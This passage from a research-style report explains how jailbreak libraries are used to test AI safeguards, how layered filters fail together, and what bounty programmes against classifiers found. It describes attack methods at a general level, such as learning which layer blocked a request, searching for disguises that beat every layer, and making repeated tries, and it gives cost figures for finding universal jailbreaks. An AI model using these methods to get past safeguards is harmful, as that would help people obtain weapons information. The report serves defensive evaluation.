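FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted report before publication and sent the affected companies the full transcripts. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can also request the unredacted report. FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the tests. MLCommons shares its attacks, answers and scoring records only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

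Running a test can reveal the library, because the company that hosts a model receives every prompt. Partly for this reason, MLCommons tested only open models in its first full benchmark, which let it control who kept the data. Its results therefore don't cover hosted models, even though a secret library would help to test their filters. Other benchmarks limit the damage from leaks. SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions, while JBDistill regenerates its prompts.

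Even summary results can help an attacker choose a target. Before deciding what to release, MLCommons considered how severe, widespread and reversible the worst realistic harm in each category would be, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models it tests. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give reliable margins of error.

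## How a jailbreak library is used to test safeguards

A jailbreak library supplies the test prompts. To get a result from them, testers have to decide what counts as a harmful answer, how many harmful answers make a jailbreak universal, and what it means if none appear.

### One test run

Suppose testers want to know whether an attack that combines role-play, a claim of authority and a translation works on chemical-weapons requests. They take goals from the library's chemical domain, insert each one into the attack, and send the finished prompt to the model. They record whether the service blocked the request, the model declined, or an answer came back, and they grade any answer.

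FAR.AI's July 2026 test used 1,500 attacks and 360 goals, so trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 prompts per model. Timm and colleagues avoided most of these prompts by testing in three stages and dropping weak attacks early.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, to count as universal |

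Stage 1 takes only 60,000 prompts per model and rarely discards an effective attack. An attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing Stage 1, and one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance of passing. Successes are counted separately for each domain. If the role-play attack gets answers to 5 of the first 8 chemical goals, 16 of the next 24 and 50 of all 72, it reaches the last stage but isn't universal.

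Testers also need to know how often the model answers without any attack. Timm and colleagues sent each goal undisguised ten times and counted it as answered if any try succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Almost all later successes were therefore due to the attacks.

Testers record which layer stopped each request because a developer whose system fails the test needs to know whether to retrain the model or the filter. In the same baseline run, the layer that did so varied by company. Anthropic's service blocked every undisguised request to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. OpenAI's service blocked most biology and cyber requests to Sol but at most a fifth in any other domain, so the model itself probably refused most of the rest. Google's service blocked nearly all biology requests and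 almost nothing else.

### Grading the answers

The simplest grader searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". It can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal if the model apologises and then gives the harmful instructions, and it can count an attack as successful when the model agrees to help but writes nothing useful. A model judge reads the whole answer and can catch both errors, but it may wrongly count an answer as harmful because it sounds technical. With a rubric, the judge can check for each required detail separately.

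Timm and colleagues combined three scores from GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. An answer had to score at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance to the goal, and 0.5 for the share of harmful rubric items it contained. The relevance score matters when a jailbreak distorts the request. If the attacker asks for a script to overload a server and gets a working page for stealing passwords, the answer is harmful but doesn't achieve the goal.

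The team wrote the rubrics by extracting key details from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. This is quick, but a correct answer that uses a different approach from DeepSeek's may score too low, and an answer that repeats DeepSeek's errors may score too high.

Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. Its labels matched theirs on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. These figures were calculated after a second, blind review of the 84 answers where the grader and the labellers had disagreed. Before that review, the grader appeared to miss 28.5% of the harmful answers. Because the team didn't recheck the answers where both had agreed, the review could only make the grader look better.

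MLCommons preferred wrongly flagging harmless answers to missing harmful ones. For a draft benchmark in October 2025, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) compared five graders on 921 labelled items. One missed 84.8% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones, while another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. MLCommons chose a grader that missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%, and acknowledged that this wasn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

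Such errors can change a result considerably. If *h* is the true share of harmful answers, *m* the share of them the grader misses and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the measured share is

$$O = h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

With FAR.AI's overall error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to score the required 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged none, so if its error rate were the same for every jailbreak, even a perfect one would average 67% and fail. The error rate must vary, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Effective attacks probably produce clearer answers, which are easier to grade. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed only 11.4% of harmful answers.

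### Where to set the pass mark

The role-play attack that worked on 50 of 72 goals would count as universal if the standard were a majority of goals. Changing the threshold can even reverse a comparison between two models, as in this invented test of five attacks.

| Attack | Goals answered by model X | Goals answered by model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 52 |
| 2 | 57 | 49 |
| 3 | 21 | 44 |
| 4 | 12 | 40 |
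| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| **Universal at three quarters** | **2** | **0** |
| **Universal at a majority** | **2** | **4** |

Model Y looks safer under the stricter mark and more dangerous under the looser one, although nothing about the models has changed.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that enables a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. This definition favours a high threshold for calling a jailbreak universal, since someone who gets half of a weapons protocol still can't complete it. But an attacker can switch techniques when one fails. If the four attacks that beat model Y work on different goals, together they might cover all 72. A count of universal jailbreaks doesn't show this, so testers should also report how many goals no attack could unlock.

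### Whether the answers are any use

A jailbroken model may comply and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on science questions normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. These scores may understate the loss because they can include lucky guesses. If each question had four options, as is common in such tests, guessing would score 25%. Corrected for this, the share of questions the model knew would be about 66% normally, and 32% and 10% under the jailbreaks. A grader that checks only for compliance would count all three cases as equally successful.

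*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name. The tax is the share of normal performance that a jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy on questions with known answers. Some jailbreaks cost the model up to 91% of its accuracy. The tax had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded, so testers can't infer one from the other. More capable models did not pay less.

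Newer models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences, a safe substitute for weapons questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. For each jailbreak and test, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. One reason is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot.

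The loss also depends on the task. Across the models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse lost 40%. Developers therefore can't yet assume that the tax is gone, but Zhu and colleagues are right to advise against relying on it for safety, because the strongest configuration lost only 2% under one attack that an automated search had tuned against Anthropic's filters.

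### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI ran the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on four leading models. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it passed in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal, random attacks | Universal, expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
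| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided attacks. Expert-guided attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Both types did well in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* describes the 448 attacks as distinct, but many share techniques, so they don't represent 448 separate weaknesses.

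The test conditions slightly favoured the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues ran these two at their highest reasoning setting throughout. They ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium in the first stage and still found no universal jailbreaks. They also found none in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

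A more careful estimate in the technical report assumes an attacker who tries one attack at a time, tests it on 8 goals, and pays for a full test only if it works on at least half of them. The full test takes 103 attempts, enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Without the 8-goal test, the median for Grok rises to $925.

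### What no successes imply about cost

FAR.AI could put a lower bound on the cost for Fable 5 and Sol even though it found nothing. If a share *s* of all possible attacks is universal, the chance that *n* random ones all fail, $(1-s)^n$, is roughly $e^{-sn}$. This falls to 5% when $sn = -\ln 0.05$, which is about 3, so after *n* failures the testers can be fairly confident that *s* is at most 3/*n*. Someone trying attacks at random needs 1/*s* attempts on average, which is then at least *n*/3. With *c* as the cost of testing one attack, the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak is

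$$C \ge \frac{c\,n}{3}$$

If 1,000 attacks at a hypothetical $10 each all failed, the bound would be about $3,300. If 2,000 had failed, it would be about $6,700 for the same model. The bound therefore depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. Its technical report gives the same figure of $14,200 wherever random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini.

The bound also applies to the average cost. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker has a 3% chance of finding a working one in the first ten tries. The calculation assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and chooses attacks at random, and it leaves out the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes. A skilled attacker might spend far less, and someone without the software might spend far more. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the dollar figures because it stayed the same when Timm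 and colleagues varied their assumptions.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. The count does treat serious and mild lapses alike, and FAR.AI itself calls its standard a minimum. But differences in severity don't explain why two competing models withstood all 1,500 attacks when 249 of them worked on Gemini.

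### The resilience gap

FAR.AI counts working attacks. MLCommons instead measures how much a model's behaviour worsens under attack. Goel and colleagues define the *resilience gap* as

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate}_{\text{ordinary}} - \text{safe rate}_{\text{attacked}}$$

where the safe rate is the share of answers that the grader judges acceptable. They sent 1,200 hazardous prompts in 12 categories to 39 open text models, first unchanged and then rewritten with each attack. The average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. All 39 models scored worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one of the benchmark's five grades. For five models that also accept images, the safe rate fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, although the team had tried only two attacks on them and one model scored better under attack.

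Readers need a model's safe-response rates both with and without attack, as well as the gap between them, because an unsafe model can have a small gap. A model that answers half of all hazardous prompts acceptably, attacked or not, has a gap of zero, but it is more dangerous than one whose rate falls from 95% to 75%. The sexual content category had the smallest gap, 6.4 points, partly because its safe rate was only 59.28% before any attack.

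The average also understates how well the strongest attacks work. If three attacks each produce harmful answers 10% of the time and a fourth does so 90% of the time, the average is 30%, but an attacker who knows the fourth can get harmful answers 90% of the time. Goel and colleagues found that a few attacks had a major effect and one had almost none, so adding weak attacks to the library would make every model look more resilient.

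Grading errors make the size of the gap uncertain. If the grader's measured error rates held for answers to attack prompts, only about 19% of those answers would have been harmful, not the 40% it flagged. The same rates can't hold for answers to ordinary prompts, because the grader would then have flagged about 29.7% of them even if all were harmless, and it flagged only 20%. It may wrongly flag more harmless answers when a prompt looks like an attack, which would widen the gap without any change in the models' behaviour. All 39 models were also open and anonymous, and are now at least a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current hosted systems.

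### Retesting after an update

*Regression testing* means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The developer reruns the jailbreak library whenever the model, a filter or a threshold changes. Goel and colleagues also recommend rerunning it when a new class of attack appears, and releasing a new version only if its resilience gap is within a set limit.

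The Grok results show why the developer should compare results attack by attack and domain by domain. According to Timm and colleagues, the expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Anyone who tested only biology would have concluded that the update made Grok safer.

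Totals can mislead in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attack prompts succeed on the old version of a model and 90 on the new one, but only 30 succeed on both. The update fixed 70 failures and introduced 60. With *b* failures fixed and *c* introduced, a standard check for paired results is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{70-60}{\sqrt{130}} \approx 0.88$$

A value below about 2 could easily be chance, so the developer has no good evidence of an improvement but still has 60 new failures to investigate. Some of these failures may also be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer should send each prompt several times. The same grader has to score both versions. If the grader changes, the developer should regrade the old version's saved answers.

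In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that investigators got information useful for planning an attack from each chatbot within 12 hours. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 answers on GPT-6 Astra and reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying old requests also can't show what the investigators would have tried next if Astra had refused them.

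### What a static pass proves

Failing a static test is strong evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, because the testers have found an attack that works. Passing shows only that the attacks in the library failed against that version of the system on the day of the test. Methods missing from the library, such as automated searches that adapt to the model's answers, might still work.

Results from single prompts are also a poor guide to longer conversations. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with a single prompt and from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could adapt over several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a buyer who chose by the single-prompt score might not get the model that best resists attacks over several turns.

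Anthropic made a similar criticism of single-prompt tests in a paper on 13 November 2026. In one example, described by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to each answer, then failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A simulated user can follow up on a partial answer, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. However, the conversation differs from run to run, so developers need more runs to compare two versions.

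The paper also criticises refusal rates as a metric, because a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well while failing people who need help. Anthropic wants tests to count unnecessary refusals too.

It warns that model judges can overlook harmful details in an answer that includes a warning, prefer longer answers, and favour models from their own developer. That last bias could have affected FAR.AI's comparison, because an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's Sol. FAR.AI's human check of 100 answers from the earlier GPT-5.5 offers some reassurance. The labellers at first found five jailbreaks that the grader had missed, but on blind review they decided that none had really succeeded.

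## How much protection each added layer gives

A test of a whole service shows how often attacks get through, but not whether another filter would be worth adding. That depends on how many attacks the new filter would catch that the existing safeguards miss. The argument for adding it, *defence in depth*, is that one safeguard can stop what another lets through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to fighting an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective on its own. Layering safeguards is standard advice, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody states how much protection each layer adds.

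### Multiplying the misses

Suppose a service has an input classifier, a model trained to refuse and an output classifier, and each misses 5% of attacks. If they miss independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.000125 = 0.0125\%$$

or one in 8,000. With more layers the odds soon look extraordinary. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), each safety technique fails 10% of the time, and ten of them failing independently would all fail together once in ten billion times.

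Independence means that an attack that has beaten the first layer has no better chance than any other of beating the second. That is hard to believe, since the attacks that beat the first layer are generally the better disguised ones. If each later layer misses 60% of what the earlier ones missed, the share becomes

$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018 = 1.8\%$$

which is 144 times as many. The two later layers are still useful, because together they stop 64% of the attacks that reach them, but under independence they would stop 99.75%. Testing each layer separately can't tell the two cases apart, since all three layers could show 95% recall in both.

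For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the layers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}$$

With two layers that each miss 5% of attacks, the 60% in the example corresponds to a ρ of about 0.58. But even a ρ of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 1.2%, almost five times as much. With two layers that each miss half of all attacks, the same ρ raises it only from 25% to 30%. Multiplying the miss rates therefore gives the largest relative error for good filters, which companies most want to rely on.

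The formula applies only if either check can block an attack by itself, so a cascade that blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it counts as one layer.

### Repeated tries

An attacker needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. With three independent layers, *p* is 0.0125%, and 10,000 tries give about a 71% chance. With the correlated layers, *p* is 1.8%, and just 100 tries give an 84% chance.

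An attacker can use a program to make 10,000 tries, so limiting the number of tries matters too. If the company closes an account after 50 blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has a 0.6% chance of getting past the independent layers and a 60% chance of getting past the correlated ones. These figures assume the attacker changes the text each time, since resending the same text achieves little if the filter always gives it the same score.

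### Why filters miss the same attacks

Engineers use the term "common cause" for an event that disables several protections at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses the Fukushima nuclear disaster as its example. The plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, and one tsunami knocked out several of them together.

For AI safeguards, *SAGE* (2026) lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as common causes. If two filters learned from the same synthetic examples, for instance, an attack unlike any of them may get past both. A common cause also limits what more layers can achieve. Let γ be the share of attacks on which a common cause defeats every layer, and let the layers otherwise miss independently at rates $\varepsilon_j$. The share that gets through is then

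$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j \varepsilon_j$$

If γ is 1% and each layer misses 5% of the rest, three layers let through 1.012% of attacks and four let through 1.001%. The company would gain much more by halving γ than by adding a fifth layer.

Having separate teams build the layers helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

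Language models also share errors outside programming. In a test on forecasting questions, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At those levels, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families to about 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and names overlapping training data as a likely cause. Part of that agreement comes from the measure, which subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so a surprising event gives all of them an error in the same direction. Forecasting is also very different from detecting weapons requests, so these numbers are a reason to doubt that filters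 fail independently, but they don't show how correlated filter errors are.

Each added layer may also give less protection as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

An attacker can deliberately make several layers fail together by searching for a disguise that works on all of them. Tests on ordinary harmful requests therefore tend to make the layers look more independent than they will be under attack.

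### Checks that read different things

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best evidence that developers can lower the correlation between filters. It reports that a probe and an external classifier rank attacks less similarly than two external classifiers do. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers, with labels from another classifier, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the guarded model's internal states instead of the text. But to calculate how much protection the second layer adds, we need to know how often the classifier misses attacks that the probe missed, which the similarity of their rankings doesn't measure.

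Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much a second layer adds when checking the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. Combining one judge with a set of text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the combination missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. However, nobody was trying to evade the checks, and the rules' developers had already patched them using many of the test cases. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

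Yang's results also show why a filter's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but at least one judge in every panel of three already caught each additional action the rules caught. A crude blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions but still caught a few that such panels let through.

To find out what a new filter adds, a developer should run it on the same attacks as the existing filters, including those they already block. The test has to be large. If the first filter misses 50 of 1,000 attacks and the second misses 30 of those 50, the second filter's estimated miss rate on those attacks is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Only 30 attacks would be left for measuring what a third filter adds.

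### Seven layers tested together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. One was a guard model, a separate classifier that read both requests and answers. The others were two probes, two statistical filters on the wording, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that compares the model's answers across slightly altered copies of the prompt. They used an automated attack to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, first against each safeguard separately and then against several together.

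| Set-up | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% |
| Strongest of the six weaker layers, alone | 65% |
| Six weaker layers, multiplying their separate rates | 14% |
| Six weaker layers, predicted from requests that beat each one separately | 47% |
| Six weaker layers, measured together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven layers | 2% |

Multiplying the six rates gives a poor prediction because the attack failed on 26% of requests even without safeguards, and multiplication counts those failures six times. Looking at which requests got past every layer avoids this mistake, but the prediction is still ten points too low. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because the attack's search is partly random and an attack that must succeed in six separate runs could fail in any of them by bad luck.

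None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone. The two probes let through 75% together, while the better one alone let through 73%. Nearly all of the full stack's protection came from the guard model. The full stack let through 2% and the guard model alone 3%, a difference too small to credit to the other six layers. Those layers might contribute more against attacks that the guard model catches less often, such as a second kind that raised its miss rate from 3% to 19%.

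Much of the overlap in failures came from the requests themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the unguarded model answered each request, the correlation among the six weaker layers fell by 71%. A developer who sees two filters fail on the same requests may therefore gain more by retraining the model on those requests than by looking for a different kind of filter.

The layers also made the system almost unusable. The unguarded model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, and the full stack refused 83. Counting every request that at least one layer refused on its own gives 60. The other 23 refusals occurred only when the layers were combined, because some layers change what the model reads or how the system chooses its answer, which affects later layers.

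These models are small and old, and several of the safeguards are simpler than anything a leading company would rely on, so the percentages are weak evidence about current services. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the six weaker layers together also let through more than predicted, 6.3% rather than 1.3%.

False positives accumulate as filters are added. Three filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent. The total is lower if the mistakes overlap, so using diverse filters, which helps catch attacks, also tends to increase false positives. A fair comparison between a stack of filters and a single filter therefore gives both the same overall false positive rate, as Anthropic did when it compared its classifiers.

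### Adding a weak layer

An off-the-shelf moderation model is the easiest layer to add. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested two of them separately on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. One was OpenAI's moderation service, which checked both requests and answers, and the other was Meta's Llama Guard 3. One automated attack succeeded on 88% of harmful requests without a filter and on more than 50% with either filter. OpenAI's service also made the system refuse considerably more harmless requests that contained alarming words.

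The attack had up to 45 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed. If the tries were independent, an 88% success rate per request would mean that each try had a 4.6% chance of succeeding, and a 50% rate would mean 1.5%. A filter could therefore stop about two thirds of the tries that would otherwise succeed and still let the attack succeed on half of the requests. This estimate is rough because the attack learned from earlier tries, but it shows how a layer can block many attempts without giving much protection against someone who keeps trying.

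### FAR.AI's open pipeline

FAR.AI and researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pipeline of open models consisting of an input filter, a model trained to refuse harmful requests and an output filter (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, 2025). The best filter they found was Google's general-purpose Gemma 2, given written instructions and a few examples. It did better than purpose-built filters such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard.

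The strongest existing attack tested against a pipeline of layered safeguards succeeded on 0% of a set of requests about catastrophic weapons. An attack designed for the layers succeeded on 71%, and an attack prepared on another system, without access to the target, succeeded on 33%.

The 0% therefore reflected the existing attack more than the pipeline. That attack had done better against the model without filters than the one designed for the layers, so a tester who ranked the two on an unguarded model would have picked the wrong one. The 71% also shows that correlation isn't the only problem with the arithmetic. To succeed 71% of the time, the attack had to get past every layer at least that often. Each layer's miss rate had gone up, so the rates developers had measured on older attacks no longer applied.

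McKenzie and colleagues' tests favoured the defence by letting the filters wrongly block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate. In other ways they favoured the attack, because the models were probably much smaller than commercial ones and the filters hadn't had the extensive training that Anthropic gives its classifiers. The tests covered only English requests about weapons.

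### Hiding which layer acted

The 71% result depended on the attacker seeing which layer had blocked a failed attempt. Against three independent layers that each miss 5% of attempts, blind guessing takes 8,000 tries on average. If, with that information, the attacker could work on each layer separately and the partial solutions still worked together, about 60 tries would be enough.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that every refusal have the same format and arrive after the same delay, whichever layer caused it. A year later, in July 2026, FAR.AI tested four commercial models and could still tell, on some services, whether the company's service had blocked a request or the model itself had refused it.

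Using the same message for every blocked request makes false alarms harder to resolve. A chemist who receives it can't tell whether a single word triggered the filter by mistake, in which case rephrasing might help, or whether the company prohibits the whole subject. She also can't report the mistake precisely. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a filter has switched them to a weaker model. This helps them understand the answer they get, but it also lets attackers know that a filter acted. A company could give detailed explanations only to customers it has vetted, which would help those customers while revealing less to attackers.

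Uniform timing slows down the quick refusals. If an input filter needs a fifth of a second and an output filter typically blocks after eight seconds, the input filter's refusals have to wait eight seconds too. Streaming is a bigger difficulty, because an answer that stops in the middle plainly wasn't blocked by an input filter. To hide this, the service would have to hold back each answer until the output filter had finished. At 50 tokens a second, users would wait 12 seconds for a 600-token answer that would otherwise start appearing almost at once. Holding back answers would also prevent users from seeing the harmless-looking beginning of an answer that the filter later stops. The delay on every harmless answer is probably too long for most chat services, but it may be acceptable for a narrow group of high-risk subjects.

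McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, so that attackers can't practise on a copy. Users would hardly notice this directly, but it would make it harder for outside researchers to check a private filter for false alarms. It isn't clear how much separation is enough. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are specially trained versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which the public can use but not download. Secrecy also has limits, since the attack with a 33% success rate was developed without access to its target.

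## How layered filters fared against attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers get further when they know more about a system's defences and can make more attempts. Published tests differ widely on both, with attackers ranging from volunteers with a chat window to government specialists whose accounts were exempt from bans. Comparing the results therefore requires knowing who broke each filter and how much access and effort they needed.

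### Off-the-shelf attack software

Existing software can adapt a prompt automatically. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian institute AI4I, used such a tool to try four families of attack on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. The tool made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and three model judges voted on each apparent success.

Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept revising their attempts. The judges rechecked only apparent successes, so they could correct false alarms but could not catch harmful answers that the initial grader missed. The ten categories also extend well beyond the weapons and cyber requests that Anthropic's strictest filters cover, so the study is weak evidence about those filters.

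### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic's first large human test was a bounty programme for the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. About 800 people applied and the company invited 405. Roughly 183 of those were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants knew how the system was designed. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which of the resulting answers had passed, and try again.

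In February 2025 Anthropic followed this with a week-long demonstration that was open to the public and covered only chemical weapons.

| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | 339 people |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Task | Ten CBRN questions | Eight chemical-weapons questions |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, then one retry | Automated grading during the attempt |
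| Pass mark for an answer | Half the rubric score of an unguarded model | Enough detail in common with an unguarded model's answer |
| Anthropic paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four, one of them with a fully universal jailbreak |

Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 3,242 to 7,417 hours on the bounty (90% range). The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of that range. The estimate is based on usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, which may have inflated the total.

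Participants submitted 113 reports, nine of which answered more than six questions at half detail. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Even across all their reports combined, no participant answered more than six. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

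Participants with the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The bounty therefore shows that a very strict filter can withstand many motivated attackers, but no company could run a general chatbot with a filter that strict.

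Sharma and colleagues also took a random tenth of the bounty queries and measured how often they succeeded against different safeguards. About 16% got a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards, and 14% from one with trained refusal alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attempts that got past the other two layers. This is useful evidence of what a second filter adds, because the queries came from people trying to beat both filters. The 16% is low probably because participants had changed the questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer gave the forbidden answer.

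To estimate what this means for a real weapons project, the team imagined one with *N* independent steps. It gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant, and a 40% chance of a partial one. If partial answers were useless, the chance of detailed help with every step would be

$$0.6^N$$

which is 0.6% for ten steps. The team calls its model illustrative, and the independence assumption is doubtful for the same reason as with layers of filters, since a technique that works on one question will often work on similar ones. An attacker may also be able to find a missing step in a textbook.

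### One universal jailbreak in a week

No participant got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and substantially adapt the technique for some questions. The other two participants got all the answers, but not through one technique that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

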